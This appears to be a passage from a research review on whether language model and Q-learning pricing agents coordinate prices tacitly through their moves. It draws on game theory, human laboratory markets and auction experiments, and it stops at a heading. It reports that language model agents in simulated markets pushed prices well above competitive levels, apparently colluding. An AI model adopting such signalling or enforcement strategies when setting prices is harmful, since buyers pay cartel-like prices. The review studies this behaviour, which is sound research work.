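# Do Capable Language Model Agents Signal and Coordinate Through Their Actions Alone?

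## What it means to communicate through moves

Tacit coordination occurs when two or more players settle on compatible choices without exchanging messages. Two people who approach each other in a narrow corridor coordinate this way when each steps to their own right. Economists study it mainly among competing firms, whose prices sometimes rise together and stay high even though the firms haven't communicated.

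In the simplest case, two sellers of similar products each set a price every round and then see what the other charged. They have no other contact. In recent simulated experiments, researchers let large language models make both sellers' decisions, and prices often rose well above the competitive level. This looks like an agreement, but whether it is one depends on how the models reached those prices. They may send and read signals through their prices, they may share the same defaults and so arrive at the same prices separately, or they may follow fixed habits that only resemble a deal from the outside.

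Game theorists call the sellers' situation a repeated game: the same players face the same choice round after round and can see what happened before. Repetition gives a move a second use. In a single round a price only brings in profit, but over many rounds it can also change what the other seller expects or does later. A move that a player makes at least partly for that reason is an action signal, and it often costs the player something at once. A tacit agreement is a shared pattern of play that each side expects the other to keep, and to defend if somebody breaks it. The defence is enforcement, a response to a deviation that makes the deviation unprofitable. (When the player is a program, "expects" is shorthand for how its choices depend on what the other player is likely to do.)

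Players can also coordinate without any signal by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on this with a game called Bargaining Table. Two players separately assign each of several discs on a 9×9 board to one of two squares, and both lose 20% of a disc's value whenever their assignments for it differ. Neither player sees the other's choices beforehand, so they have no signal to interpret, and any match comes from both finding the same answer natural.

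### The market in most of the experiments

Most of the pricing experiments share one simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built it for tabular learners, algorithms that keep a table of estimated values and update it by trial and error, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, carried it over to language models. Demand follows a logit formula, a standard way of dividing buyers among products according to how attractive each product is. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$, its product gets the weight $w_i = \exp[(a-p_i)/\mu]$, buying nothing gets the weight $w_0 = \exp(a_0/\mu)$, and the seller sells

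$$q_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \ge 1} w_j + w_0}$$

and earns the profit

$$\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i .$$

Here $a$ is the quality of the product, $c$ is the cost of making one unit, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ is differentiation, or how different the products seem to buyers. When $\mu$ is small, a small price gap moves almost all buyers to the cheaper seller. The usual values are $a=2$, $c=1$, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$. The last term of the denominator is then 1, and $q_i$ is seller $i$'s share of the buyers.

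Two prices serve as benchmarks. One is the Nash price, at which no seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each unit but loses some buyers, and in the logit market these effects cancel where $p - c = \mu/(1-q)$. With two sellers and $\mu = 0.25$, this happens at a price of about 1.47. Each seller then serves 47.1% of the buyers at a margin over cost of $0.25/(1-0.471) = 0.473$, and earns 0.223 a round.

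The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. An owner of both products loses a sale only when a buyer chooses neither, so the condition becomes $p - c = \mu/(1-2q)$. This gives a price of about 1.925, which some papers round to 1.93. Each seller earns 0.337, and 27% of buyers buy neither product, compared with 6% at the Nash price.

To compare experiments, Calvano and colleagues place the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale between these two benchmarks:

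$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi^N$ is Nash profit and $\pi^M$ is monopoly profit. This is the collusion index, 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. It is a measure of profit, and profit can mislead about prices. If both sellers charge 2.35, far above the monopoly price, so many buyers leave that each earns 0.223 again and the index returns to 0. At still higher prices it turns negative. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, who runs a four-seller version of the market, therefore reports a price index beside the profit index, because some of those markets drifted to prices at which sellers earned less than under competition while buyers paid more than under a cartel.

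### What a lone price rise costs

Suppose both sellers charge the Nash price, and seller A wants both to charge the monopoly price. A cannot propose this, but it can charge 1.92 and see how the other seller responds. The table gives the profits for that round and for several rounds that might follow, calculated from the formulas above using unrounded prices.

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Collusion index |
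|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.92 | 1.47 | 0.118 | 0.368 | 0.17 |
| 1.92 | 1.66 | 0.201 | 0.412 | 0.73 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1 |

If A jumps to the high price alone, its share of buyers drops to 13% and its profit for that round falls from 0.223 to 0.118, a loss of 0.105. If B follows in the next round, A earns 0.337 instead of 0.223, a gain of about 0.115 a round, so A recovers the loss after roughly one round of joint high prices. The loss is small over a long game. Calvano and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which means that each round's profit counts 95% as much as the previous round's. With that discount factor, a one-round jump is worth trying if A sees even a one-in-twenty chance that B will follow and that both will then stay at the high price.

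While A charges 1.92, B earns 0.368 if it keeps its price unchanged and 0.337 if it matches A's. Its most profitable reply is a modest rise to 1.66, which earns 0.412. B therefore gains in the short run by not following A, or by following only part of the way, and has a reason to match A in full only if it thinks A will otherwise lower its price again.

In the third row of the table, A charges a high price whatever happens, and B takes as much advantage of this as it can in each round. The index is still 0.73, so it can be high even when the two sides have no agreement and neither is defending anything.

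### Why the payoffs leave the outcome open

A patient pair of sellers can sustain the monopoly price. The textbook strategy for doing so is the grim trigger, under which each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts and then charges the Nash price for good. Undercutting brings 0.412 once and 0.223 ever after, where keeping to the high price brings 0.337 every round. With $\delta$ for the discount factor, keeping to it pays when

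$$\delta > \frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223} \approx 0.39 ,$$

which agrees with the threshold of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give for their market. At a discount factor of 0.95 the condition holds with a great deal to spare.

But the same reasoning supports many other outcomes. The sellers can sustain a common price of 1.70 with a discount factor of only about 0.17, and they can also sustain any other common price between 1.47 and 1.92, as well as many arrangements in which one seller charges slightly less than the other. Charging the Nash price in every round is an equilibrium too, since neither seller gains by deviating alone. A theorist who knows the payoffs and the sellers' patience can list the patterns that would hold once both sellers expected them, but can't tell from this which pattern, if any, they will come to expect.

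Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* that the set of equilibria is often the same whether or not firms talk, because illegal promises bind nobody. Talking helps firms choose among these equilibria. Firms that do not talk have to choose through their prices, and for a long time economists had little to say about how. Byrne and de Roos (2016), in *Learning to coordinate*, observed that theories of collusion explain how firms carry out an agreement but not how they start one. They studied fifteen years of petrol prices at every station in one city. In the published version, Byrne and de Roos (2019) describe a transition of about three years in which the dominant firms led price rises and ran price experiments until they had created focal points for the rest of the market.

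*Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) models how cooperation begins. Each of two players chooses between a high and a low price and is privately either patient or myopic. A myopic player always chooses the low price, so a single high price reveals that a player is patient. A patient player would cooperate permanently once sure that the other is patient too. But raising the price is risky because the rival may misread the move, or understand it and still decline to cooperate, so a patient player might prefer that the other go first. In the equilibria Harrington and Zhao focus on, patient players therefore randomise between raising the price first and waiting.

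Waiting has a meaning in this model as well. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a player assigns to the other being patient, and $q$ the probability that a patient player raises its price in a given round. After a round in which nobody has moved, the belief falls to

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha(1-q)}{1-\alpha q} .$$

If $\alpha$ starts at one half and $q$ is 0.3, one silent round lowers $\alpha$ to 0.41, so each player's caution makes the other more doubtful. Harrington and Zhao prove that the chance of cooperation starting in the next round falls towards zero as failures accumulate but never reaches it, and that two willing players may never cooperate.

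It is uncertain how far this carries over to the logit market. The model assumes that the low price has at least as large an advantage against a high-pricing rival as against a low-pricing one. The logit market violates this assumption when the only prices are 1.47 and 1.92, because the low price's advantage is 0.031 against a high-pricing rival and 0.105 against a low-pricing one. Each seller still has a reason to wait for the other to lead, since the seller who waits earns 0.368 that round and the leader earns 0.118.

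### What evidence of communication must show

It makes sense to say that two players reached an outcome by communicating through their moves only if the first made a move for its effect on the second, the second responded to it as a message, and both then kept to the resulting pattern and defended it.

The first two requirements have other names in research on artificial agents with a real message channel. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or is about to do, from positive listening, in which the messages change what another agent does. They trained agents on simple two-player games with a separate message channel that agents could use without penalty. Some agents' messages carried information about the sender's next action but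 had no effect on the other player, so looking only at the sender would have wrongly suggested that the two were communicating. To test for listening, the researchers swapped one message for another, held everything else fixed, and checked whether the receiver's choice changed.

A pricing game makes that test much harder to run. Lowe and colleagues keep messages strictly separate from actions, and their messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In the two-seller market, a seller's price is both the message and the action. An experimenter can't change what A's price might mean to B without also changing B's sales, and B may be reacting to the sales. Biologists face the same ambiguity in animals. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* quotes Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal, which requires that the act evolved because of its effect on others and that the response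 evolved to be affected by the act. This definition excludes a shove, even though a shove also makes another animal move.

A price change can move a rival by changing its incentives, without communicating anything. When A raises its price to 1.92, a rival B that considers only the current round's profit still raises its own price from 1.47 to 1.66, because A's customers have become easier to win. Seeing one price rise follow another is therefore not enough to show that B received a message. A rise by B all the way to 1.92 is stronger evidence, because it gives up 0.075 of profit in that round, so something other than that round's profit must explain it. However, a habit of copying the rival's last price would explain it as well as a message would.

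A failure to respond is also hard to interpret. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on languages that artificial agents develop among themselves, counts an agent as having listened even if it processes a message and then disregards it. By that standard, a seller who understands an invitation but prefers to take 0.368 has communicated successfully, yet an observer could not distinguish that seller from one who never noticed the invitation.

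A costly move suggests that the first requirement is met but doesn't prove it. A seller might jump to 1.92 to invite the other seller to follow, to find out how demand reacts, or by mistake. One useful check is to hide each seller's price from the other. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) runs pricing agents both with the rival's price visible and with it hidden. Whatever happens when prices are hidden can't come from sellers reading each other's prices.

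The third requirement comes from the economics of cartels. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They adopt Harrington's view that collusion involves a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. Without such a scheme, high prices may only mean that neither seller has discovered how much it could earn by cutting its price.

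Firms run by people do seem to have met all three conditions at least once. Byrne (2026), in *Negotiating Coordination*, reconstructs how petrol retailers in Melbourne bargained through prices between 2007 and 2013, when a commercial data service let them watch one another's stations in near real time. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Coles and BP raised prices first, and Woolworths followed some hours later, picking up extra customers in the gap. The delay rewarded Woolworths for going along, and Woolworths kept stretching it. When it grew too long, the leading retailer let the price cycle collapse, once selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne reads the collapse as both a punishment and the rejection of an offer. After about five years, the firms settled on an arrangement in which the leader raised prices at a handful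 of stations and waited for the others to match before going further. Margins ended up roughly 30% higher.

Byrne infers these offers and refusals from the timing of price changes, so the motives remain an interpretation. The interpretation is fairly strong, because the moves were expensive, the firms responded to each other within hours, and the moves stopped once the firms had a structure acceptable to both sides. Staff in the retailers' revenue departments set those prices by hand.

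### The agents

A language model agent in such a market is a model run in a loop. Each round, a script assembles a text prompt and sends it to the model, which writes a reply. The script then extracts a price from the reply, calculates sales and profits from the demand formula, and starts the next round.

The prompt that Fish and colleagues use has five parts. The first tells the model to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The second gives the cost of a unit and a ceiling on the price. The third lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. The fourth contains the plans and insights that the model wrote for itself in the previous round, which the prompt includes because the model retains nothing between calls. The fifth instructs the model to explain its reasoning, write new plans and insights, and set a price. The prompt does not include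 the demand formula, advice about retaliation or price wars, or any indication that the competitor is a program. A run lasts 300 rounds. Fish and colleagues also kept their queries out of the data on which the companies train later models, which closes an indirect channel between the agents and leaves prices as the only one.

Other researchers vary the details. Lee shows each agent the last 20 rounds and limits its plan and its insight to 40 words each. The untrained agents in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* see 30 rounds and choose from a menu of 33 prices. In that study, the experimenters had to add some randomness to the model's choice of words, because without it four copies of the same model played identically. Two identical sellers will charge matching prices even if neither has noticed the other.

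A model's notes about its reasons may not describe the computation that produced its price, so Lee treats them only as description. This caution applies even to notes that clearly state a plan for enforcement, like the example Lee invented to show the format, which is to stay at 2.10 and, by the following round, match any rival that goes under 2.00. A sounder method is to copy a running game, make one seller cut its price in the copy, and compare what the other seller does in the two versions. Experimenters can do this with language models, but not with petrol retailers, because the whole state of a game between two models is text.

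## What people achieve by moves alone in laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, an experimenter can seat students at separate computers, fix their costs and the demand they face, and decide whether they may talk. Economists have run markets like this since the 1960s. The results give a human standard for silent coordination and help show whether signals cause it.

### The number of sellers

In many of these experiments, sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The market price falls as total output rises, so sellers who cooperate hold their output below the Nash level. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran quantity-setting markets with two, three, four and five sellers and reviewed similar earlier experiments. Pairs restrained their output more than groups of four, and more of the pairs colluded. Their title, *Two are Few and Four are Many*, became a rule of thumb, meaning that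 four sellers are usually enough to prevent tacit collusion.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, found that collusion falls when the number of sellers rises from two to three, and again from three to four. They combined two experiments of their own, on 368 participants, with a meta-analysis of the earlier literature, which had not established whether three sellers collude more than four. Three sellers colluded more than four whether they set prices or quantities, and whether or not they were identical.

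Prices can fall very steeply as the number of sellers rises. Fonseca and Normann gave sellers 300 simulated buyers who would each pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the seller with the lowest price took the whole market. When the sellers could not talk, the average selling price was 50.4 with two sellers, 6.0 with four, 2.5 with six and 1.1 with eight.

The payoffs alone don't explain why four sellers did so badly. In a group of $n$ sellers, each earns $1/n$ of the market's profit by keeping to a common price, and can take nearly all of it once by undercutting. Under a grim trigger, cooperation therefore pays when

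$$\delta \ge \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is one half for a pair and three quarters for a group of four. Fonseca and Normann guaranteed 20 rounds and then continued with a probability of 5/6 after each one. If that probability stands in for the discount factor, four sellers could have kept the price at 100, provided they all expected one another to do so.

Still, the threshold rises with the number of sellers, so larger groups face a different temptation to cheat as well as a harder coordination problem. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separated these two effects with 360 participants, who set quantities for 20 rounds. Under the usual rules, pairs produced 1.02 times the Nash output and groups of four produced 1.30 times. Hanaki and Masiliūnas then made each seller's profit depend on the average output of its rivals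 instead of the sum, which kept the gains from cooperating and from cheating the same at every group size. The effect of group size on average output then disappeared, with output at 0.98 times the Nash level for two sellers, 0.99 for three and 1.00 for four.

This is good evidence that part of the effect of group size comes from incentives. It is weaker evidence that group size doesn't matter for coordination, because even pairs hardly restrained their output on average, so there was little collusion for a larger group to reduce. Individual choices close to the monopoly output were also still more common in pairs, at 5.8 of 20 rounds compared with 3.0 in groups of four.

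### Twelve hundred rounds

Twenty or forty rounds may be too few. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From imitation to collusion*, had people play a quantity-setting game for 1,200 rounds. The players did not know how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw what every seller had produced and earned. Within 50 rounds the markets were highly competitive, as theory predicts when people copy the most successful seller. As long as the price is above cost, the seller who produces the most earns the most, so copying that seller raises output. After about 100 rounds output began to fall, and it dropped below the Nash level without levelling off there.

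An earlier version of *From Imitation to Collusion* (Weidenholzer, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) reports that pairs ended up almost fully collusive and that groups of three often moved far toward collusion. Its statistical models of individual play suggest that people went from imitation to punishing and forgiving their rivals, "intentionally or otherwise". The players never learned which output would have earned them most in a single round.

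Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a more standard demand curve and added groups of four. Each round lasted four seconds. Three of the six pairs held output at the monopoly level, and the other three settled near the Nash level. None of the six groups of four held the monopoly output, though one came close around round 800 before drifting back. Output in the groups of four fell for about 600 rounds, then levelled off above the Nash level. Average profits in the last 400 rounds correspond to about 0.34 on the collusion index for the pairs and −0.77 for the groups of four.

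Twelve markets are a small sample, but more time evidently helped groups of four much less than pairs. The pairs took hundreds of rounds to change, while a player who understood a rival's restraint as an invitation could have answered it within a few. That looks more like gradual learning from profits than an exchange of signals, although the players didn't know the profit formula, which would have made any signal harder to read.

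### Counting the signals

Testing whether signals raise prices requires a way to tell which prices are signals. Durham and colleagues (2004) counted a price as a signal if it was at least as high as the lowest price that had failed to attract buyers in the previous round. This works only if sellers expect their rivals to repeat their last prices. A seller who posts a high price because everyone's prices are rising isn't inviting rivals to raise theirs, but the rule can still count that price as a signal.

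Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2009), in *Cooperation without Coordination*, solved this by asking sellers what they expected. Their markets had three sellers, each able to supply four units at a cost of $2 per unit. A simulated buyer took seven units at any price up to $6, and no seller could charge less than $3. The two cheapest sellers could meet all the demand, so the seller with the highest price sold nothing, and the Nash price was the $3 minimum. Rounds lasted only seconds. In the main experiment, each of 48 students played 120 rounds in one group and then 120 more in a new group. In the second 120 rounds, each seller also forecast its rivals' highest price, and earned $1 for a forecast within five cents and 50 cents for one within 25 cents.

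A seller who charges more than this forecast expects to sell nothing in that round. Davis and colleagues checked whether sellers might charge such a price because they were betting that the forecast was too low, and found that this bet would cost a seller at least half of what they could otherwise expect to earn. They therefore count a price above the seller's own forecast, or above $6, as an intended signal.

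Sellers sent 998 intended signals in the 16 forecasting markets, about 21 per seller. The older measure finds 453 signals in the same markets and misses 674 of the intended ones. It can't detect a seller who tries to slow a fall in prices. For example, it doesn't count a seller who holds at $5 while expecting both rivals to drop to $4.50, because $5 is no higher than what sellers charged the round before. In 128 of its 453 cases, it counts a signal even though the seller had expected a rival to charge more. Of the 998 intended signals, 275 didn't stand out because a rival posted a higher price in the same round.

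Rivals responded to signals in the short run. After a signal as defined by the older measure, the average transaction price in the next round was about 45 cents higher than the previous price alone would predict. After an intended signal that was visibly the highest price in the market, it was 21 cents higher. But markets with more signals were no more collusive over the whole sequence. The number of signals explained none of the differences between markets, whether it was counted by the older measure or limited to the 631 signals that were both intended and visible. The most collusive forecasting market reached 0.77 on the collusion index with 15 intended and visible signals, while another had 56 and reached 0.07.

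Signals may still be useful. With only 16 markets, the estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, 30 extra signals could go with an index about a quarter of a point higher or lower. The number of signals is also a poor measure of their effect, because a seller whose rivals both accept the first invitation has no need to repeat it, while one whose rivals keep undercutting may send dozens. Davis and colleagues expect that more signals would often help a given group, and suspect that groups differ mainly in how they react.

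They therefore looked at how sellers reacted to the previous round's prices. They measured each seller's restraint by how often the seller charged more than the minimum and undercut the previous round's highest price by no more than five cents. Prices above $6 also counted as restrained. A market's average restraint accounted for 63% of the variation in the collusion index. This result isn't true by definition, since three sellers who all priced just above $3 would score high on restraint and close to zero on the index. But both measures come from the same prices, and a seller may show restraint because its rivals do.

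A second experiment dealt with much of that problem. Davis and colleagues invited back nine of the most restrained sellers and nine of the least restrained, and placed the two groups in separate markets without telling them how they had been grouped. The most restrained sellers averaged 0.76 on the index over six markets, almost four times the average for the least restrained. The original mixed markets had averaged 0.34.

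So sellers' willingness to leave a high price standing mattered more than how many high prices they posted. The experiment doesn't show why some sellers held back. They may have recognised a rival's high price as an offer and accepted it, or they may have been slow to undercut anyone, for whatever reason. The markets also didn't look like agreements from the outside. Of the 32 sequences in the first experiment, only one settled on a single price, and that was the competitive price.

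Fonseca and Normann found a similar pattern in their silent markets. The average price sellers posted rose from 18 with four sellers to 23 with six and 29 with eight, although the prices at which buyers bought were closest to zero in the larger groups. Fonseca and Normann attribute the rise mainly to sellers in larger groups signalling more often with high prices.

### What words add

*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) measures what silent sellers lack by comparing silence with two kinds of communication in an experiment with 242 students. In one communication condition, each seller could announce one non-binding price before every round. In the other, sellers could chat freely in writing for a minute. The competitive price was 54 or 55, the monopoly price was 102, and every market lasted at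 least 40 rounds.

Harrington and colleagues also counted the rounds in which all sellers charged the same price above the competitive level, to distinguish collusion from repeated attempts to raise the price that no other seller followed.

The table puts their prices from rounds 21 to 40 on the same scale as Fonseca and Normann's, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A dash means the study did not include that case.

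| Sellers | Study | Silence | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, equal costs | Harrington and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 2, unequal costs | Harrington and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Harrington and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |
| 4 | Harrington and colleagues | – | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Fonseca and Normann | 0.50 | – | 0.94 |
| 4 | Fonseca and Normann | 0.06 | – | 0.81 |
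| 6 | Fonseca and Normann | 0.03 | – | 0.65 |
| 8 | Fonseca and Normann | 0.01 | – | 0.55 |

Announcements helped some pairs with equal costs. Five of the twelve pairs charged identical high prices, while another five stayed near the competitive level apart from some failed attempts to leave it. On average, pairs charged the same high price in 3.5 of 20 rounds in silence, 9.0 with announcements, and 18.3 with chat. With so few pairs, the differences between silence and announcements are not statistically significant by the usual standards.

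Pairs with unequal costs charged more when they could make announcements, but they hardly ever matched prices and their profits did not stabilize. A common price is the obvious proposal when two sellers are identical, but sellers with different costs may also need to agree on how to divide the buyers. They can do that through chat but not by announcing a single number. In one pair, the high-cost seller charged 82 and limited its sales to 42 units, which left 18 buyers for the low-cost seller at 90, and the two earned exactly the same.

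Announcements had almost no effect in markets with three or four sellers. Harrington and colleagues attribute this to sellers' uncertainty about what their rivals believe. In a pair, a seller who announces a high price has only one rival to convince. With three sellers, the second may believe the announcement and still not raise its price, because it doesn't know whether the third believes it too.

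The failure of announcements to help larger groups suggests that lost sales were not what kept those groups from coordinating through prices, since an announcement is a price signal without the lost sales. Announcements might instead have failed because a free promise is less convincing than a costly move, but in Davis and colleagues' markets, where sellers paid for their signals, more signaling was not associated with more collusion either.

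In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, chat raised the price in all 24 markets that began without it. The increase was largest for groups of four, whose average price rose by 75 points, compared with 43 for pairs, which had already got about halfway to the monopoly price without chat. Groups of four that chatted first had an average price of 67.0 after chat was removed, while groups of four that had not yet chatted averaged 6.0. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because groups that played two phases without chat averaged 2.8 in the first and 5.7 in the second.

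The difference comes from six markets in each condition and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and prices drifted down after the chat closed. Still, it suggests that four people can maintain an arrangement by moves alone even though they can't set one up that way. A broken arrangement is hard to repair even when sellers can chat. In four-seller markets with chat, a price that had fallen below 99 returned to 100 in the next round only 9% of the time.

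### Signals in auctions

Bidders in an auction can use their bids to communicate as well as to offer a price. When the US Federal Communications Commission sold radio spectrum in the 1990s, it offered many licences at once and let bidders openly outbid one another. *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, recounts Cramton and Schwartz's (2000) finding from the records that firms used their bids to divide the licences among themselves at low prices, and bid against firms that broke the arrangement. Some put a code in the last three digits of a bid, where it made no financial difference. The code identified the bidder or a market in which it would retaliate if a rival raised its bid. In 1997 the Commission fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for this. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000) describe bidders also using their bids to divide the spectrum in a 1999 German auction.

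Those digits come close to being a separate message channel. They cost the sender next to nothing and seem to have no ordinary business purpose, so an observer can recognise them as messages, which is rarely possible with a price. Other bids are harder to judge because outsiders don't know how much a licence is worth to a firm. A firm that stops bidding on one may be honouring a tacit deal, or the licence may just be worth little to it.

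In laboratory auctions, the experimenter knows how much each bidder values each object because the experimenter assigns those values. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran 120 markets, in each of which the same two or five people bid against each other in up to 25 auctions without talking. Each auction offered two objects, A and B, and every bidder received a new private value between 1 and 100 for each. Bidding on both objects ran at the same time and ended only when nobody had bid on either for some seconds.

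Brusco and Lopomo (2002) had worked out how two bidders could collude in such an auction through their bids alone. Each bids first on the object it values more. If they choose different objects, both stop there and pay the minimum price. If they choose the same object, they raise each other until one prefers to switch. For example, if objects A and B are worth 38 and 8 to the first bidder, and 36 and 29 to the second, both start with A. Once the first bidder has bid 8, the second can bid 9 for A and gain at most 27, or take B for 1 and gain 28, so it switches and the bidding stops. The objects sell for 8 and 1, instead of the 36 and 8 that competitive bidding would have brought. Each bidder keeps to the arrangement because the other would otherwise return to competitive bidding.

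Some people found their way to this kind of arrangement. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk call a market collusive if its average price was less than half of the competitive prediction. Where the objects had no extra value as a pair, 3 of 30 two-person markets with inexperienced bidders met that standard, and so did 10 of 18 with experienced ones. In the collusive markets the bidders took one object each in more than 80% of auctions. (When winning both objects carried a bonus, successful pairs more often took turns at buying both.)

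None of the markets with five bidders was collusive. Risk does not obviously explain this, since a bidder in an open auction who sees a rival stop colluding can start competing again within seconds. The auction's rules also matter. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, note that Sherstyuk (1999) often observed silent collusion in single-object auctions when bidders could match the standing bid instead of having to exceed it.

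In these auctions, signalling was more common in the markets that colluded. Of the 26 bidders in the collusive two-person markets without a bonus, 20 opened with their preferred object, or otherwise made their preference plain, at least three quarters of the time. Only 14 of the 70 bidders in the competitive markets did. The contrast with Davis and colleagues' sellers may arise because a bidder who opens on A proposes a particular division and reveals a preference the rival could not have known, whereas a seller who posts a high price reveals only a wish for higher prices, which everyone already knew about. But bidders might also open with their preferred object without intending a signal, so the correlation does not prove that the opening bids were messages.

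The evidence of enforcement is weaker. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk looked for bids above the bidder's own value, which risk a loss and could serve as punishment. Across all their markets, 79 bidders made such bids in two or more auctions, and only one of them was in a collusive market. In markets without a bonus, 83% of these bids came after a rival had broken the collusive pattern. This is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems, because they counted any rival who had bid more than $5 on both objects as having broken the pattern, and competitive bidders do that routinely. The stronger evidence is that experienced bidders overbid at least as often as beginners. People usually make fewer mistakes with practice, so the overbidding may have been deliberate.

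## How tabular learners reach high prices without messages

A person can recognise a rival's price jump as an invitation to raise prices too, although sellers in laboratory experiments often declined such invitations. Tabular learners lack this ability, so markets where two of them set prices give a baseline for how far prices can rise without it.

### The table and its update

The learners in Calvano and colleagues' market use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. Each seller has its own table. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the seller could charge now. The sellers choose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, so each table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges price $a$ in situation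 $s$ and the best price it knows from then on.

After each round, the seller changes only the cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest number in the row for that pair. The discount factor $\delta$ is again 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one round can move the estimate.

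Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 in the last round, and seller A's cell for charging 1.66 in that situation holds 6.00. A now charges 1.66 while B stays at 1.93. A earns 0.414, the most it can earn in one round against that price. If the highest number in A's row for the new pair of prices is 5.60, the cell becomes

$$0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times (0.414 + 0.95 \times 5.60) = 5.96 .$$

The estimate falls even though the undercut earned a very high profit, because low profits have tended to follow this pair of prices. If the highest number had been 6.30, the estimate would have risen to 6.06. A rival's retaliation can affect the table only through the profits that follow it.

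A seller that always chose the price with the highest number in its table would learn nothing about prices it had never tried, so the learners also explore by picking a price at random in round $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. With the main experiment's $\beta$ of 0.000004, two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. Two sellers can learn to collude only as this randomness fades. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a rival that prices at random can't punish anyone, so the best response to it is not collusive.

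### High prices after hundreds of thousands of rounds

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point. In the middle of the range of settings, reaching it took 850,000 rounds on average, or 97 years at one price change an hour.

The sellers' prices ended well above the competitive level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average collusion index lay between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main experiment it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Most laboratory markets with people show a much steeper decline as sellers are added. When there were two sellers, they charged the same constant price in 28% of sessions and different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices cycled.

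When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the index fell to 0.16. It was also low when the sellers had no memory of past prices. This suggests that the high prices depend on the later effects of each seller's choices.

Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in a settled pair to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, and then both prices rose back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however deep the forced cut was. More than 95% of cuts to the price that would earn the most in that round lowered the seller's overall profit. The researchers call the rival's response a punishment and conclude that the learners collude in the strict sense.

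### A rival's price only selects a row

The learner can produce this pattern without understanding anything. The rival's price and the learner's own last price select a row of the table, and the learner charges the price with the highest number in that row. A price cut by the rival leads to the same row whether it was forced by an experimenter, a random trial or a deliberate attack. The numbers in the row come from the profits that followed earlier visits, often when the rival's table was different. The table also doesn't relate neighbouring prices to each other, so a learner can visit a row for a rival price of 1.66 a thousand times and learn nothing about 1.70, the next price on the menu.

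This helps explain why a seller forced to make a small price cut goes lower still in the next round, before its rival has retaliated. Mechanically, both sellers have looked up the same pair of prices, each in its own table, and found a low price there. Calvano and colleagues are tempted to say that the seller that made the cut takes part in its own punishment.

A learned price can still resemble an action signal. Because the update counts later profits, a learner may come to favour a price for what its rival usually does next. But the rival has to respond that way many times before the learner's choices change, so the learner can't make a speculative first offer or recognise one from its rival.

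Any meaning a price acquires is also specific to the two sellers that trained together. When Calvano and colleagues gave settled sellers new partners with the same kind of training, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered as the sellers kept learning, which took less than a tenth of the original time but still tens of thousands of rounds.

### Collusion, or a failure to undercut

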